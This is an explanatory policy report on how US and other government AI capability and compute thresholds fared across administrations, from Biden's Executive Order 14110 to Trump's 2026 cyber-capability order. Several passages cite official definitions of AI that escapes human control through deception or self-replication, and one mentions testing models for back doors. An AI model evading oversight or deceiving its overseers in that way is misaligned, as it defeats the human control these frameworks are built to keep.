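# Whether government AI capability thresholds survive a change of administration

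## What capability thresholds are and how governments adopt them

A capability threshold is a level of measured ability at which an AI model becomes subject to extra duties or checks. Officials worry about abilities such as finding exploitable flaws in software and helping an untrained person make a biological weapon. A compute threshold is a limit on the arithmetic used to train a model. Regulators use it as a stand-in for ability because a developer can estimate the arithmetic before training starts, when there is no model to test. The United States, the European Union and a few American states have adopted capability or compute thresholds since 2023, and more than two dozen governments have said they intend to develop some together.

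Several of the leaders behind these decisions have since left office. Their successors could keep some parts of a framework and drop others. For example, a testing centre can keep working after a president revokes the order that gave it its task, and a law can stay on the books while nobody applies it.

### From measurement to consequence

According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, anyone designing a threshold rule has to answer five questions. They must decide which risks the government wants to counter, which models could pose those risks, what officials can measure to identify those models, what value of that measure to set as the threshold, and what a developer must do once a model exceeds it.

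In October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, the *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Executive Office of the President, 2023), which set a threshold for compute. A company training a model with more than 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic, had to tell the federal government about its training plans, its protection of the finished model against theft, and the results of its red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. The order defined the models of concern by their abilities, such as automated cyberattack or evading human control, and used 10^26 as a placeholder until the Secretary of Commerce could settle on better criteria.

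President Donald Trump's Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), uses a capability threshold. Officials measure a model's cyber skills with classified benchmarks, and the Director of the National Security Agency determines whether it is a "covered frontier model". The developer may then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model. The order does not define a covered frontier model, as the Congressional Research Service pointed out in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It leaves agencies to decide how capable a model must be to qualify.

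Anyone with a rough idea of a training run's size can work out whether it exceeds 10^26 operations. Only officials with clearance, and the developers they share results with, can know where the cyber threshold is set, so a later administration could change it without many outsiders noticing. Capability tests are also harder to run, and they have to wait until the model exists. Heim and Koessler would therefore use compute first, as an easy way for regulators to identify which models to examine, and then use capability tests to decide which safeguards each of those models needs.

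### Counting the arithmetic

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Developers cut the training text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token the computer runs the model forward to make a prediction, at a cost of about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition), and then backward to work out how each parameter should change, which costs about four more. Hence the usual estimate, where C is training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens:

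C ≈ 6ND

Take a model with a trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens:

C ≈ 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 = 1.02 × 10^26 FLOP

That model's training compute is 2% above Biden's threshold and about ten times the European Union's, which is 10^25. The same formula reproduces an entry in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), a widely used study of how to divide a compute budget between parameters and data. The entry gives 1.59 × 10^26 for a trillion parameters and 26.5 trillion tokens.

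It is an approximation suited to "dense" models, which use all their parameters on every token. The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models, accepts any method that a provider judges accurate to within 30%. With that margin, the model above could have used between 0.71 and 1.33 × 10^26 FLOP, so it could be above or below Biden's threshold. Providers may also estimate compute from the hardware, multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed actually used. On the Commission's assumptions for Nvidia's H100 chip (a peak of 989 trillion operations a second, half of it used), 20,000 chips would take about four months to train the example model.

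The choice of which compute to count matters more than the rounding. The Commission counts the compute a developer spends generating private synthetic training data, including samples it later discards. It excludes safety evaluations, failed experiments, and the training of a larger "parent" model from which the developer distils a smaller one. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the main large run, arguing that the known statistical link between compute and performance applies to that run and not to later refinements. A government can therefore raise or lower a compute threshold in effect, without changing the number, by changing what developers have to count. The EU's number is set in a regulation, but its counting rules are in guidelines that the Commission can amend or withdraw by itself.

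### The forecast inside every threshold

Whoever sets a capability threshold has to predict which level of ability will be dangerous and when models will reach it. Either prediction can be wrong even if the other is right.

For compute, the first prediction depends on several links. More training compute tends to lower a model's error in predicting its data, lower error tends to go with greater ability, and greater ability tends to go with greater risk. Each link is loose, and even Heim and Koessler, who favour compute thresholds, call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. The chosen thresholds also reflect what officials expected. By July 2024 nobody had officially reported a general model above the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP, whereas the European threshold already covered a handful, probably including GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. The American threshold is therefore consistent with a belief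 that danger lay with the next generation of models, and the European one with a belief that the current generation already deserved scrutiny.

The second prediction is how soon models will reach the threshold. Training compute for notable models was growing about fourfold a year when Heim and Koessler wrote. At that rate, it grows tenfold in roughly 20 months, well within one presidential term. A leader who sets a threshold at ten times the compute of existing models late in a term is in effect writing a rule for a successor to apply.

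A compute threshold can also become outdated. Better algorithms get the same ability out of less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold. Reasons to raise it are that experience may show the models above it to be harmless, and that falling prices bring smaller firms over it. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that refinements after the main training run can improve a model's abilities as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in compute would. In *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study Heim co-wrote for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) found that the link between pre-training compute and ability had weakened, partly because newer models gain from reasoning for longer when they answer a question. They advised regulators to use compute to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models rather than to track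 a fixed level of ability, and said their recommendations would probably have been different a year earlier.

With a capability threshold, officials no longer have to guess a model's abilities from its training compute, but they still have to guess what harm those abilities could cause. They must judge which benchmark score corresponds to a real attack on a power grid, how fast defenders will patch, and whether 30 days is enough time to find out. The Congressional Research Service raised the 30-day question about Order 14409, along with the possibility that agencies would write the criteria too narrowly.

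Leaving a threshold unchanged is also a decision for a new leader, because a fixed compute figure covers more models every year as training runs grow. It also misses more of the capable small ones. A successor who opposes the threshold can accept that AI is dangerous and argue that the last government misjudged when the danger would arise.

### From company policies to the Seoul summit

AI companies developed the idea of tying safeguards to dangerous abilities. In September 2023, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sorted models into safety levels by the harm they could do, with stronger protections at each higher level. OpenAI followed in December with the first version of its Preparedness Framework, under which it would grade models from low to critical risk in areas such as cybersecurity and biological threats. Both companies promised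 to take certain precautions before going further if a model had certain abilities.

Britain and South Korea made this close to an industry norm at the AI Seoul Summit. On 21 May 2024 they announced that sixteen companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese firm Zhipu.ai, had accepted the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, to monitor how close its models came to them, and to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. If no safeguard could keep a risk below its threshold, the company would not develop or deploy the model. The companies also agreed to define their thresholds with input from trusted actors, including home governments "as appropriate". More organisations had joined by February 2025, according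 to the UK government's page for the commitments.

The written commitments are serious, but each company sets its own threshold, tests its own model against it and decides how to respond to the result. The signatories also reserved the right to change their approach if they publicly explained why.

The governments themselves agreed to less. On 22 May ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union adopted the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). They wrote that AI could pose severe risks if it meaningfully helped non-state actors seeking chemical or biological weapons, or if it evaded human oversight, for instance through deception or unauthorized self-replication. They "plan to collaborate" with companies, academics and civil society to identify the level at which risks become severe, "with the ambition of developing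 proposals" before the French summit. They did not set a numerical threshold, choose a test, or require any action when a threshold is crossed.

The UK government's press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, presented this as countries agreeing "for the first time" to develop shared risk thresholds. That is accurate if "develop" is read strictly, as agreeing to work on thresholds rather than adopting them. In the release, Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, said that companies would establish thresholds beyond which they would not release their models, while countries would collaborate to set thresholds where risks become severe. Only the company thresholds came with a consequence. The governments had given themselves a task and a deadline, and a later minister who opposed the task could simply stop working on it.

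### Who can undo what

Governments have adopted thresholds, or promised to, in forms ranging from a joint statement to a law. The form largely determines who has to act to end the commitment.

| Form | Who can undo it | What that takes |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Any government that signed | Silence is enough |
| Voluntary agreement | The company or the government | Withdrawal, or new terms |
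| Executive order | The sitting president | Another order |
| Agency rule | The agency, a court, or the legislature | In the United States, usually a new rulemaking with public comment and stated reasons |
| Statute | The legislature, or a court | A new law, or a ruling that the old one is invalid |

Statements of intent are at the weak end. In the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), the leaders of ten countries and the European Union affirmed the importance of working together, but a court would not hold a new prime minister to it. Voluntary agreements can have more substance. The Congressional Research Service describes agreements that gave the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement laboratory, access to major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after their public release. These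 agreements last as long as both sides find them useful, which may be a long time.

An executive order binds federal agencies immediately, and a president can revoke it just as quickly. Trump rescinded Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, with a single order that covered many of Biden's actions. An agency rule takes longer to repeal because American courts expect the agency to explain the change, though Congress can also strike down a recent rule by resolution if the president signs it. Repealing a federal statute requires both chambers of Congress and either the president's signature or a two-thirds vote to override a veto. Statutes offer less protection where one party controls both the government and the parliament, as in Britain after most elections, because the new majority can usually repeal them.

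The table applies to a whole framework only when one legal instrument contains all of it, which is rarely the case. Biden's order left its compute figure to the Commerce Secretary. The European law lets the Commission amend the 10^25 figure through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation, without going back through the full legislative process. A successor who cannot repeal a statute may still control the threshold in it, or the budget of the people who do the measuring.

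### Five parts and a test of survival

A framework therefore has five parts to judge separately: the legal instrument, the body that does the measuring, the threshold, the consequence of crossing it, and the name. A part survives if it still operates under the next administration, even if someone has renamed it. The US model-testing centre, which is part of NIST, was called AISI until June 2025, then CAISI, and has been called CAISSI since autumn 2026. These changes count only against the name, and the centre itself survives if it still tests models.

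A reporting duty that no official enforces does not operate, so it has not survived, even if its text is intact. A threshold whose figure officials have revised under the framework's own updating procedure has survived, because it still determines which models face the consequence. A part that a president abolishes and later brings back in similar form counts as a new adoption. The Congressional Research Service noted that some tasks in Order 14409 resemble tasks in Order 14110, but the president signed Order 14409 more than sixteen months after Order 14110 was revoked. The similarity suggests that the problem persisted or that officials remembered an earlier answer to it, but it does not show that the earlier framework lasted.

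A change of administration means that a new head of government takes office, whether or not the governing party changes. In the United States in January 2025, both the leader and the party changed. In Canada two months later, Mark Carney succeeded Justin Trudeau as prime minister, and both were Liberals. A new party brings other voters and donors, and often a campaign promise to undo its rival's work. A new leader of the same party keeps most of the coalition but may have different priorities and advisers. Partisanship is the more likely cause if frameworks are abandoned only when the party changes, whereas personal priorities or inattention explain more if frameworks are abandoned about as often when a party changes only its leader.

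Some policy changes have nothing to do with a change of administration. Trump revoked one AI framework in January 2025 and adopted another in June 2026, with no presidential election in between. Governments revise their policies mid-term as the technology and the news change, so a reversal in a new leader's first year is evidence of the new leader's effect only to the extent that it goes beyond what the previous leader might have done anyway.

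## What the United States kept and dropped after January 2025

Joe Biden's framework lasted just under fifteen months. Trump revoked the order that established it, Executive Order 14110, on the day he took office, and the duty to report large training runs ended with it. The centre that Biden's officials had set up to test models stayed inside NIST and kept working, soon under a new name. Because most leading developers work in the United States, this change of government bears more directly than any other on whether thresholds survive. It is also the only change of party there since Biden adopted a threshold.

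### What companies had to report

Biden's order applied the reporting duty to "dual-use foundation models". *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023) defines these as models that are trained on broad data, mostly without human labels, have at least tens of billions of parameters and work across a wide range of contexts. They also perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples were making it much easier for non-experts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; finding and exploiting software flaws automatically; and escaping human control through deception. A model that could help someone make a nerve agent met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards, such as training it to refuse.

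The order's placeholder thresholds were 10^26 for models in general and 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. The biology threshold was a thousand times lower, presumably because a specialised biology model can become dangerous with far less training. Anyone who acquired a large computing cluster also had to report its location and total power. A cluster counted if its machines were in one data centre, were connected at over 100 gigabits a second, and could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second.

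The cluster figure could alert officials before a training run began. At full theoretical speed, a cluster of that size reaches the general threshold in:

10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days

An owner would have needed about 101,000 H100 chips to have a reportable cluster. A cluster of that size would reach the biological threshold in about 17 minutes at full speed, or about 34 minutes at half speed.

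Developers also had to say who held a model's weights (its trained parameters). Until NIST wrote guidance on red-teaming, they had to report the results of any tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. A company that reported its results could still release the model, because the reporting provisions did not require a licence or set a test that a model had to pass.

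Biden based these reporting requirements on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president prepare American industry to support national defence. The Act allows the president to obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", including for studies of what the country's industry can supply. The Commerce Department argued that makers of aircraft, sensors and security software were building AI into their products, so the government needed to know which models existed, how reliable they were and whether an enemy could steal or misuse them. Some Republicans in Congress thought this stretched the law too far. Using the Act meant Biden didn't need a new law from Congress, but it also made the reporting duty depend on whether the president of the day wanted the information.

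### The rule Commerce did not finish

The reporting duty took effect. On 26 January 2024, two days before Biden's deadline, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that also runs export controls, sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing models covered by the duty. The bureau collected their answers and then tried to make the survey a regular requirement.

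The bureau's proposed rule appeared in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September 2024. Any American person or company conducting a training run above 10^26 operations, or planning one within six months, would have to notify the bureau by email every quarter. The same requirement would apply to large clusters. The bureau would reply with questions about training plans, security, ownership of the weights and red-team results, and the company would have 30 days to answer. A company with nothing more to report would have to confirm that for seven quarters in a row before it could stop emailing the bureau. Officials planned a separate survey for the biological models.

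Few companies would have had to do this. The bureau estimated that zero to 15 exceeded the thresholds, and that the general compute figure was above "all or virtually all models in use". It put the total burden at 5,000 hours a year, or about 333 hours each if 15 companies shared it equally. So when Trump took office, officials had barely enforced the threshold and could point to little they had caught with it. Hardly any companies had built a compliance department around it.

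The bureau was also already changing the threshold. Its draft raised the networking speed for a reportable cluster from 100 to 300 gigabits a second and dropped the condition that the machines share one data centre, so that owners could not avoid reporting by splitting a cluster between buildings. The bureau also expected to revise the technical conditions over time, which might limit how many more companies had to report. Biden's 10^26 threshold might well have changed under a Democratic successor.

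Comments closed on 11 October 2024, and the department did not publish a final version in the 101 days before the inauguration. *Trump's Week One Actions on AI, What's Affected, and What Comes Next*, an explainer published that month by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, reports that Trump's general freeze on new regulations stopped the proposal until his own officials had reviewed it. The freeze also covered a second proposal, from January 2024, under which American cloud companies would have to report foreign customers who used their machines to train large models. That proposal built on an order from 19 January 2021, the last full day of Trump's first term, so Biden had kept and extended a predecessor's policy.

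A final rule would have been harder to remove, but it could still have been dropped. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would rescind Biden's last-minute export rule on advanced chips and model weights, and its head told staff not to enforce it in the meantime. Officials did not need to rescind the draft rule, because once the order behind it was revoked, they could leave it unfinished.

### Two orders in one week

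Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*. The White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* later put the number of Biden orders and memoranda it revoked at 78. In the version published by the Federal Register (2025), the AI order is item (ggg), between an order on COVID-19 vaccination for federal workers and one on sanctions over violence in the West Bank. The statement of purpose criticises policies on diversity, immigration and climate but does not mention AI.

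The repeal of the AI order, Executive Order 14110, seems to have been deliberate. Trump had promised it during the campaign, and three days after it he signed a replacement devoted to AI, Executive Order 14179. The replacement's text in the Federal Register (2025) refers to Order 14110 as already revoked, though people sometimes cite the replacement as the order that revoked it, because it mentions revoking "certain existing AI policies". The replacement made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and contained no threshold, no reporting duty and no new testing body. It gave Trump's advisers 180 days to write an action plan.

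The two orders set up overlapping reviews of everything agencies had done under Biden's order. Order 14148 assigned its review to the directors of the Domestic Policy Council and the National Economic Council. Order 14179 assigned its review to the president's science adviser, his special adviser for AI and crypto, and his national security adviser. They were to identify any action that might conflict with the new policy, and agency heads would then suspend, revise or rescind it. Where that took time, agency heads had to grant every exemption the existing rules allowed.

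Officials were therefore to review Biden's AI policies one at a time, and could keep some of them. According to ARI, career staff in that position usually start nothing new, wind down what the reviewers dislike, and return to normal only when the new leadership has approved a programme. On his first day, Trump also left in place Biden's January 2025 order to speed up the building of AI data centres on federal land.

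### Why the testing centre outlived the order

Press coverage in early 2025 suggested that the government's testing centre, the US AI Safety Institute, would probably close. Biden's officials had presented it as part of his programme. The Department of Commerce (2023) announced the institute two days after Order 14110, headed the announcement with the words "At the Direction of President Biden", and said that the institute would support the department's duties under the order. When Trump revoked the order, Bloomberg Law's *Role of AI Safety Institute Uncertain After Trump Repeals EO* (2025) reported that the future of the institute's roughly 30 employees was in doubt. A month later, Fortune (2025) judged the institute "effectively done for", after reports that the administration was about to dismiss as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 staff.

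Biden's order had given tasks to the Secretary of Commerce and to NIST, and the department had set up the institute to carry them out, using powers it already had. Order 14148 cancelled those tasks by revoking Biden's order, but it did not remove the department's powers. It included the usual clause that nothing in it impairs a department's legal authority. As ARI explained that month, staff could continue their work unless Trump told the department to change course.

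The standing powers also did not protect the centre from the department itself. A Commerce Secretary could have closed it without asking Congress, because Congress had never passed a law to establish it. ARI and an industry association had led more than 45 organisations, including Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon and Palantir, in asking for such a law. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had tried to establish and fund the centre through an appropriations bill, and Brookings, a Washington think tank, recorded his pledge in February 2025 to reintroduce legislation. In Bloomberg Government's *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump*, Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican from South Dakota, praised the efficiency of having one technical service for the whole government.

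ARI had campaigned for the centre and had reason to make support for it sound broad, but the companies and Republicans it named are real. One of ARI's predictions was also specific enough to test. It expected the centre to get a new name about innovation and American leadership. On 3 June 2025 the centre became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Department of Commerce announced the change in *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), which kept the centre inside NIST.

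The centre belonged to a non-regulatory agency and its standards were voluntary, so it had never been able to limit anybody. Lutnick still presented the change as a clean break, saying that national security had been a pretext for censorship and regulation "for far too long" and that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". The Department of Commerce's list of new tasks is better evidence of what he changed.

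Much of the work carried over. In 2023 the department wanted standards for the safety, security and testing of models, and places where researchers could evaluate them. In 2025 it wanted guidelines for measuring and improving security, voluntary agreements with developers, and unclassified evaluations of abilities that could threaten national security. It dropped standards for authenticating AI-generated content and the instruction to align work with sister institutes abroad, such as Britain's. Lutnick added two tasks for the centre, guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments and studying rival countries' AI systems, including possible back doors.

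The 2025 list also named fewer dangers. Lutnick told the centre to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. These examples cover two of the three dangers in Biden's definition but omit the third, a model that evades human control. The centre could still have studied that danger, since "such as" left the list open, but Lutnick no longer asked for it by name.

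### The testing agreements and the security memorandum

The centre had signed its access agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. They did not depend on the 10^26 threshold or the Defense Production Act, so a new president who wanted to end them would have had to tell the centre to stop.

Lutnick's statement told the centre to establish voluntary agreements with developers, the same method under a new mandate. It did not mention the two existing agreements, but they survived and testing continued. In September 2025 both companies published accounts of joint work with the renamed centre, and OpenAI described security flaws that the centre's testers had found in its ChatGPT Agent product.

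The national security memorandum that Biden signed in October 2024 is a less clear case. It covered the use of AI in defence and intelligence, and made the testing centre the government's main contact with developers for voluntary testing. Order 14148 did not include it among the 78 revocations, but told the National Security Advisor to review every Biden-era national security memorandum and recommend to Trump by 6 March 2025 which ones to rescind. The order did not require anyone to publish the recommendations. In the first week, ARI counted the memorandum as not yet rescinded, but noted that much of its guidance depended on the testing centre.

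Neither order settled the legal standing of Biden's memorandum, but the centre kept the job the memorandum had given it. Lutnick's statement made CAISI "industry's primary point of contact" in the government for testing commercial systems. Because the next administration had adopted the arrangement, the centre no longer needed the memorandum to justify its role.

### Finished work

Revoking an order does not withdraw what agencies have already published. By January 2025, NIST had issued its generative AI profile, a guide to managing the risks of systems that produce text and images, and the Department of Energy had released AI tools to help with permits. ARI expected finished projects like these to survive unless someone in the new administration objected to a particular one. It thought ongoing programmes and unfinished regulations were at greater risk because both need officials to keep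 working on them.

The National AI Research Resource was a pilot scheme, run by the National Science Foundation, that gave researchers computing power, data and models. Biden's order had called for it, and it was due to run until January 2026. ARI expected existing projects to continue while staff held off on new ones, which can make a programme look healthy for a year before it ends.

Trump's advisers took more care with documents that still governed how agencies behaved. Order 14179 gave the Office of Management and Budget 60 days to revise two memoranda on how federal agencies buy and use AI. ARI had thought the memoranda were vulnerable because they restricted "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" uses, terms that the new administration disliked. The Office issued replacements in April 2025, so agencies still had instructions on AI, now rewritten by Trump's officials.

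NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023) announced the centre's consortium in the same week as the institute. The consortium grew to more than 280 organisations, according to a later NIST notice. Like the institute, it dropped "safety" from its name and became the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium.

### What the AI Action Plan told the centre to test

The plan Trump had asked for appeared in July 2025 as *America's AI Action Plan*. Most of it is about building data centres, removing regulation and selling American technology abroad. The aim of one section is for the government to be "at the forefront of evaluating national security risks in frontier models", meaning the most advanced ones. NIST includes the plan among the policies that give the agency its AI work.

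The plan put CAISI in charge of those evaluations, in partnership with the developers and with help from agencies with expertise in cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. The centre was also to examine foreign systems for back doors and other malicious behaviour, compare American models with those of rival countries, and study Chinese models for signs of state censorship. NIST was to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its main AI risk framework, which suggests that the administration wanted to keep using an edited version.

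Within six months of revoking Biden's order, the administration had again asked the same government laboratory to find out whether new models could help with weapons or cyberattacks. It had not restored any way to make developers take part, so a company could decline to share a model without breaking any rule. The plan also set no threshold of compute or ability at which testing should begin. For the time being, the centre's work depended on which models companies offered and which ones its staff chose to examine.

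### The five parts together

| Part of the framework | Before 20 January 2025 | By the end of July 2025 | Did it survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal instrument | Executive Order 14110 | Revoked by Order 14148 | No |
| Measuring body | US AI Safety Institute, inside NIST | Still inside NIST, with revised tasks | Yes |
| Threshold | 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for biological models | No figure in the replacement order or the plan | No |
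| Consequence of crossing it | Mandatory reports: one survey, and a proposed quarterly rule | No duty to report; voluntary testing continues | No |
| Name | AI Safety Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | No |

The measurement centre is the only one of the five that lasted, and there are at least four possible explanations. The first is legal. The order and the draft rule were easy to undo, while the centre relied on powers that the revocation did not affect. That explains why the centre survived January, but not why Lutnick renamed it in June when he could have closed it. The second is that the centre had supporters in industry and in both parties, whereas hardly any company had a stake in the reporting duty. Third, the new administration may have found the centre useful, especially for studying Chinese models. Fourth, the administration may have objected to compulsion, since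 everything it dropped was mandatory and everything it kept was voluntary.

These explanations cannot be told apart here because they all predict the same outcomes. The compulsory parts also had the weakest legal footing and the fewest defenders. Separating the explanations would require different cases, such as a compulsory threshold written into a statute or a voluntary testing body that industry disliked. The five rows are also not independent, because the same few people decided most of them within the same six months.

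The party and the president also changed together, so the case cannot show whether another Republican would have done the same, or whether a Democrat would have kept a threshold that the department was already revising. It is even weaker evidence of how often thresholds are dropped. Someone who starts by treating every rate of survival after a change of party, from 0 to 100%, as equally plausible, and then sees one compute threshold dropped, can be 95% confident only that the rate lies between about 1% and 84%.

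## The capability threshold the Trump administration adopted in 2026

On 2 June 2026, more than sixteen months after revoking Biden's order, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which established a new AI threshold based on what a model can do in a cyberattack. Officials keep the threshold's level secret, and participation is voluntary for developers. The order shows what an administration that had campaigned against Biden's rules did when it wanted its own threshold, and how much of the earlier framework it reused. It is not evidence of how a successor treats an inherited threshold, because the same president revoked the old order and signed the new one.

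### How a model becomes a covered frontier model

The order, as published in the Federal Register, gave three departments 60 days to develop a classified process for benchmarking the cyber abilities of AI models and to choose the level at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The departments were the Treasury, the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) working through the National Security Agency (NSA), and Homeland Security working through its cybersecurity agency, CISA. They had to consult several bodies, including NIST, but the order does not mention the testing centre inside NIST.

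The director of the NSA makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that one official both sets the standard and judges models against it, and that nobody outside can catch a mistake. She would bring in federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors and leave the final decision with the agencies.

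A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building qualifies. If the model does, the developer can give officials access to it, on agreed secrecy and security terms, for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The developer can also help officials choose those partners, with the aim of better protecting critical infrastructure from cyberattack. Because the 30 days come before this limited release, the public may have to wait longer.

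Much of the rest of the order concerns defence. The Treasury was to form a clearinghouse through which companies and agencies find software flaws and coordinate repairs. CISA was to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. Officials thus want to inspect models above the threshold and also want defenders to have them early, whereas Biden's compute threshold was only for inspection.

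Section 3(c) provides that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The administration gave up very little with this clause because, as Just Security points out, it could not lawfully have created such a requirement without a statute, and the order does not invoke one. The clause also governs only how to read section 3. Section 5 preserves agencies' powers under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

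### The draft Trump cancelled in May

Trump had been about to sign a nearly identical order in late May. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House invited AI executives to a signing ceremony in the Oval Office, then cancelled it after an overnight campaign by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar. Sacks reportedly dismissed the draft as something wanted by "doomers", people who expect AI to end in catastrophe. Trump said he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

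The May draft would have let developers give the government access for up to 90 days, which the June order cut to 30. Some officials had earlier compared the oversight they had in mind to that of the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines before sale. But Lennett found that both texts called the framework voluntary and ruled out mandatory licensing.

Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* credits Sacks with more. Its source said that he and Ryan Baasch, deputy director of the National Economic Council, had pushed for the clause against licensing. The source also said that Sacks had obtained the 30-day window, a voluntary framework where some colleagues wanted a mandatory one, and a promise that the order would apply only to advanced models. This account is consistent with Lennett's if Sacks won some of these points before the May draft existed.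 However, it relies on one unnamed person, and a comparison of the two texts confirms only the shorter window.

Even so, pressure from the president's own allies cut the length of government access by two thirds in about two weeks, all under one president. A new president who made the same cut would probably have got the credit or blame for it.

### What Claude Mythos Preview had to do with it

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking abilities. Most accounts treat it as the cause of the order, and the timing is consistent with that. Around the end of April, White House officials briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on early plans for oversight, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). On 5 May the Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.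 The first version of the order was ready for signature before the end of May. The law firm Paul, Weiss described the preceding sixteen months as "totally hands-off".

The order's contents are stronger evidence than its date. Its threshold covers only cyber abilities, although Biden's definition and Trump's own AI Action Plan both included biological and chemical weapons. Officials worried about advanced models in general would probably have kept biology in. The clearinghouse for software flaws also makes most sense if officials expected AI to find a great many of them soon.

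The published attributions are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because the writers were watching the same events and often talking to the same people. The order does not name Mythos, and its statement of purpose mentions only "new national security considerations". A faction was also ready to use the episode. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* called the order a win for Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, who had wanted security to count for more in judging models.

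Mythos therefore explains why the administration acted in the spring of 2026 and why it chose cyber abilities, but not why the framework is voluntary or why the window is 30 days. The lobbying by Sacks and others better explains those two features.

The threshold is consistent with the guidance Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave the testing centre in 2025, when he told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks". In 2023 automated hacking was still a forecast, and it was one of the dangers Biden wanted reports on in advance. By the summer of 2026 a company had demonstrated it. The two administrations may have disagreed more about whether to make rules before a model capable of automated hacking existed than about whether one would be dangerous.

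### Export controls and the argument about licensing

On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and Fable, two Anthropic models. Anthropic had to withdraw both from public access, presumably because a company that serves the public online can't easily keep foreign users out. Two weeks later OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said the government had requested the limited release. RANE (2026), a risk consultancy's report, quotes OpenAI as objecting to such a process as a "long-term default". The administration cleared a broad launch by 8 July, twelve days after the limited one.

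Adam Conner bases his argument on these events in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published in August by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. He concedes that no single step creates a licence, but argues that together they put the president in charge of what standards a new model must meet, who gets it early and when everyone else does. OpenAI may have agreed freely, but it had just seen the government force a rival's models off the market. Conner calls all this a stark contradiction of section 3(c).

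Critics on the right reached a similar view. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, described a "licensing system in disguise" and considered it worse than a formal one in one respect, because companies have no procedure for disputing decisions. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute told Semafor that the administration seemed headed for something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's rules. The agreement among these critics carries some weight because they disagree about how much regulation AI needs.

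Conner overstates his case about the wording. Section 3(c) limits what section 3 authorises, and the Commerce Department was using its export powers, which come from elsewhere. A lawyer for the administration could therefore defend both the clause and the controls. But that defence supports Conner's practical argument, because it means the clause never protected developers from the export powers.

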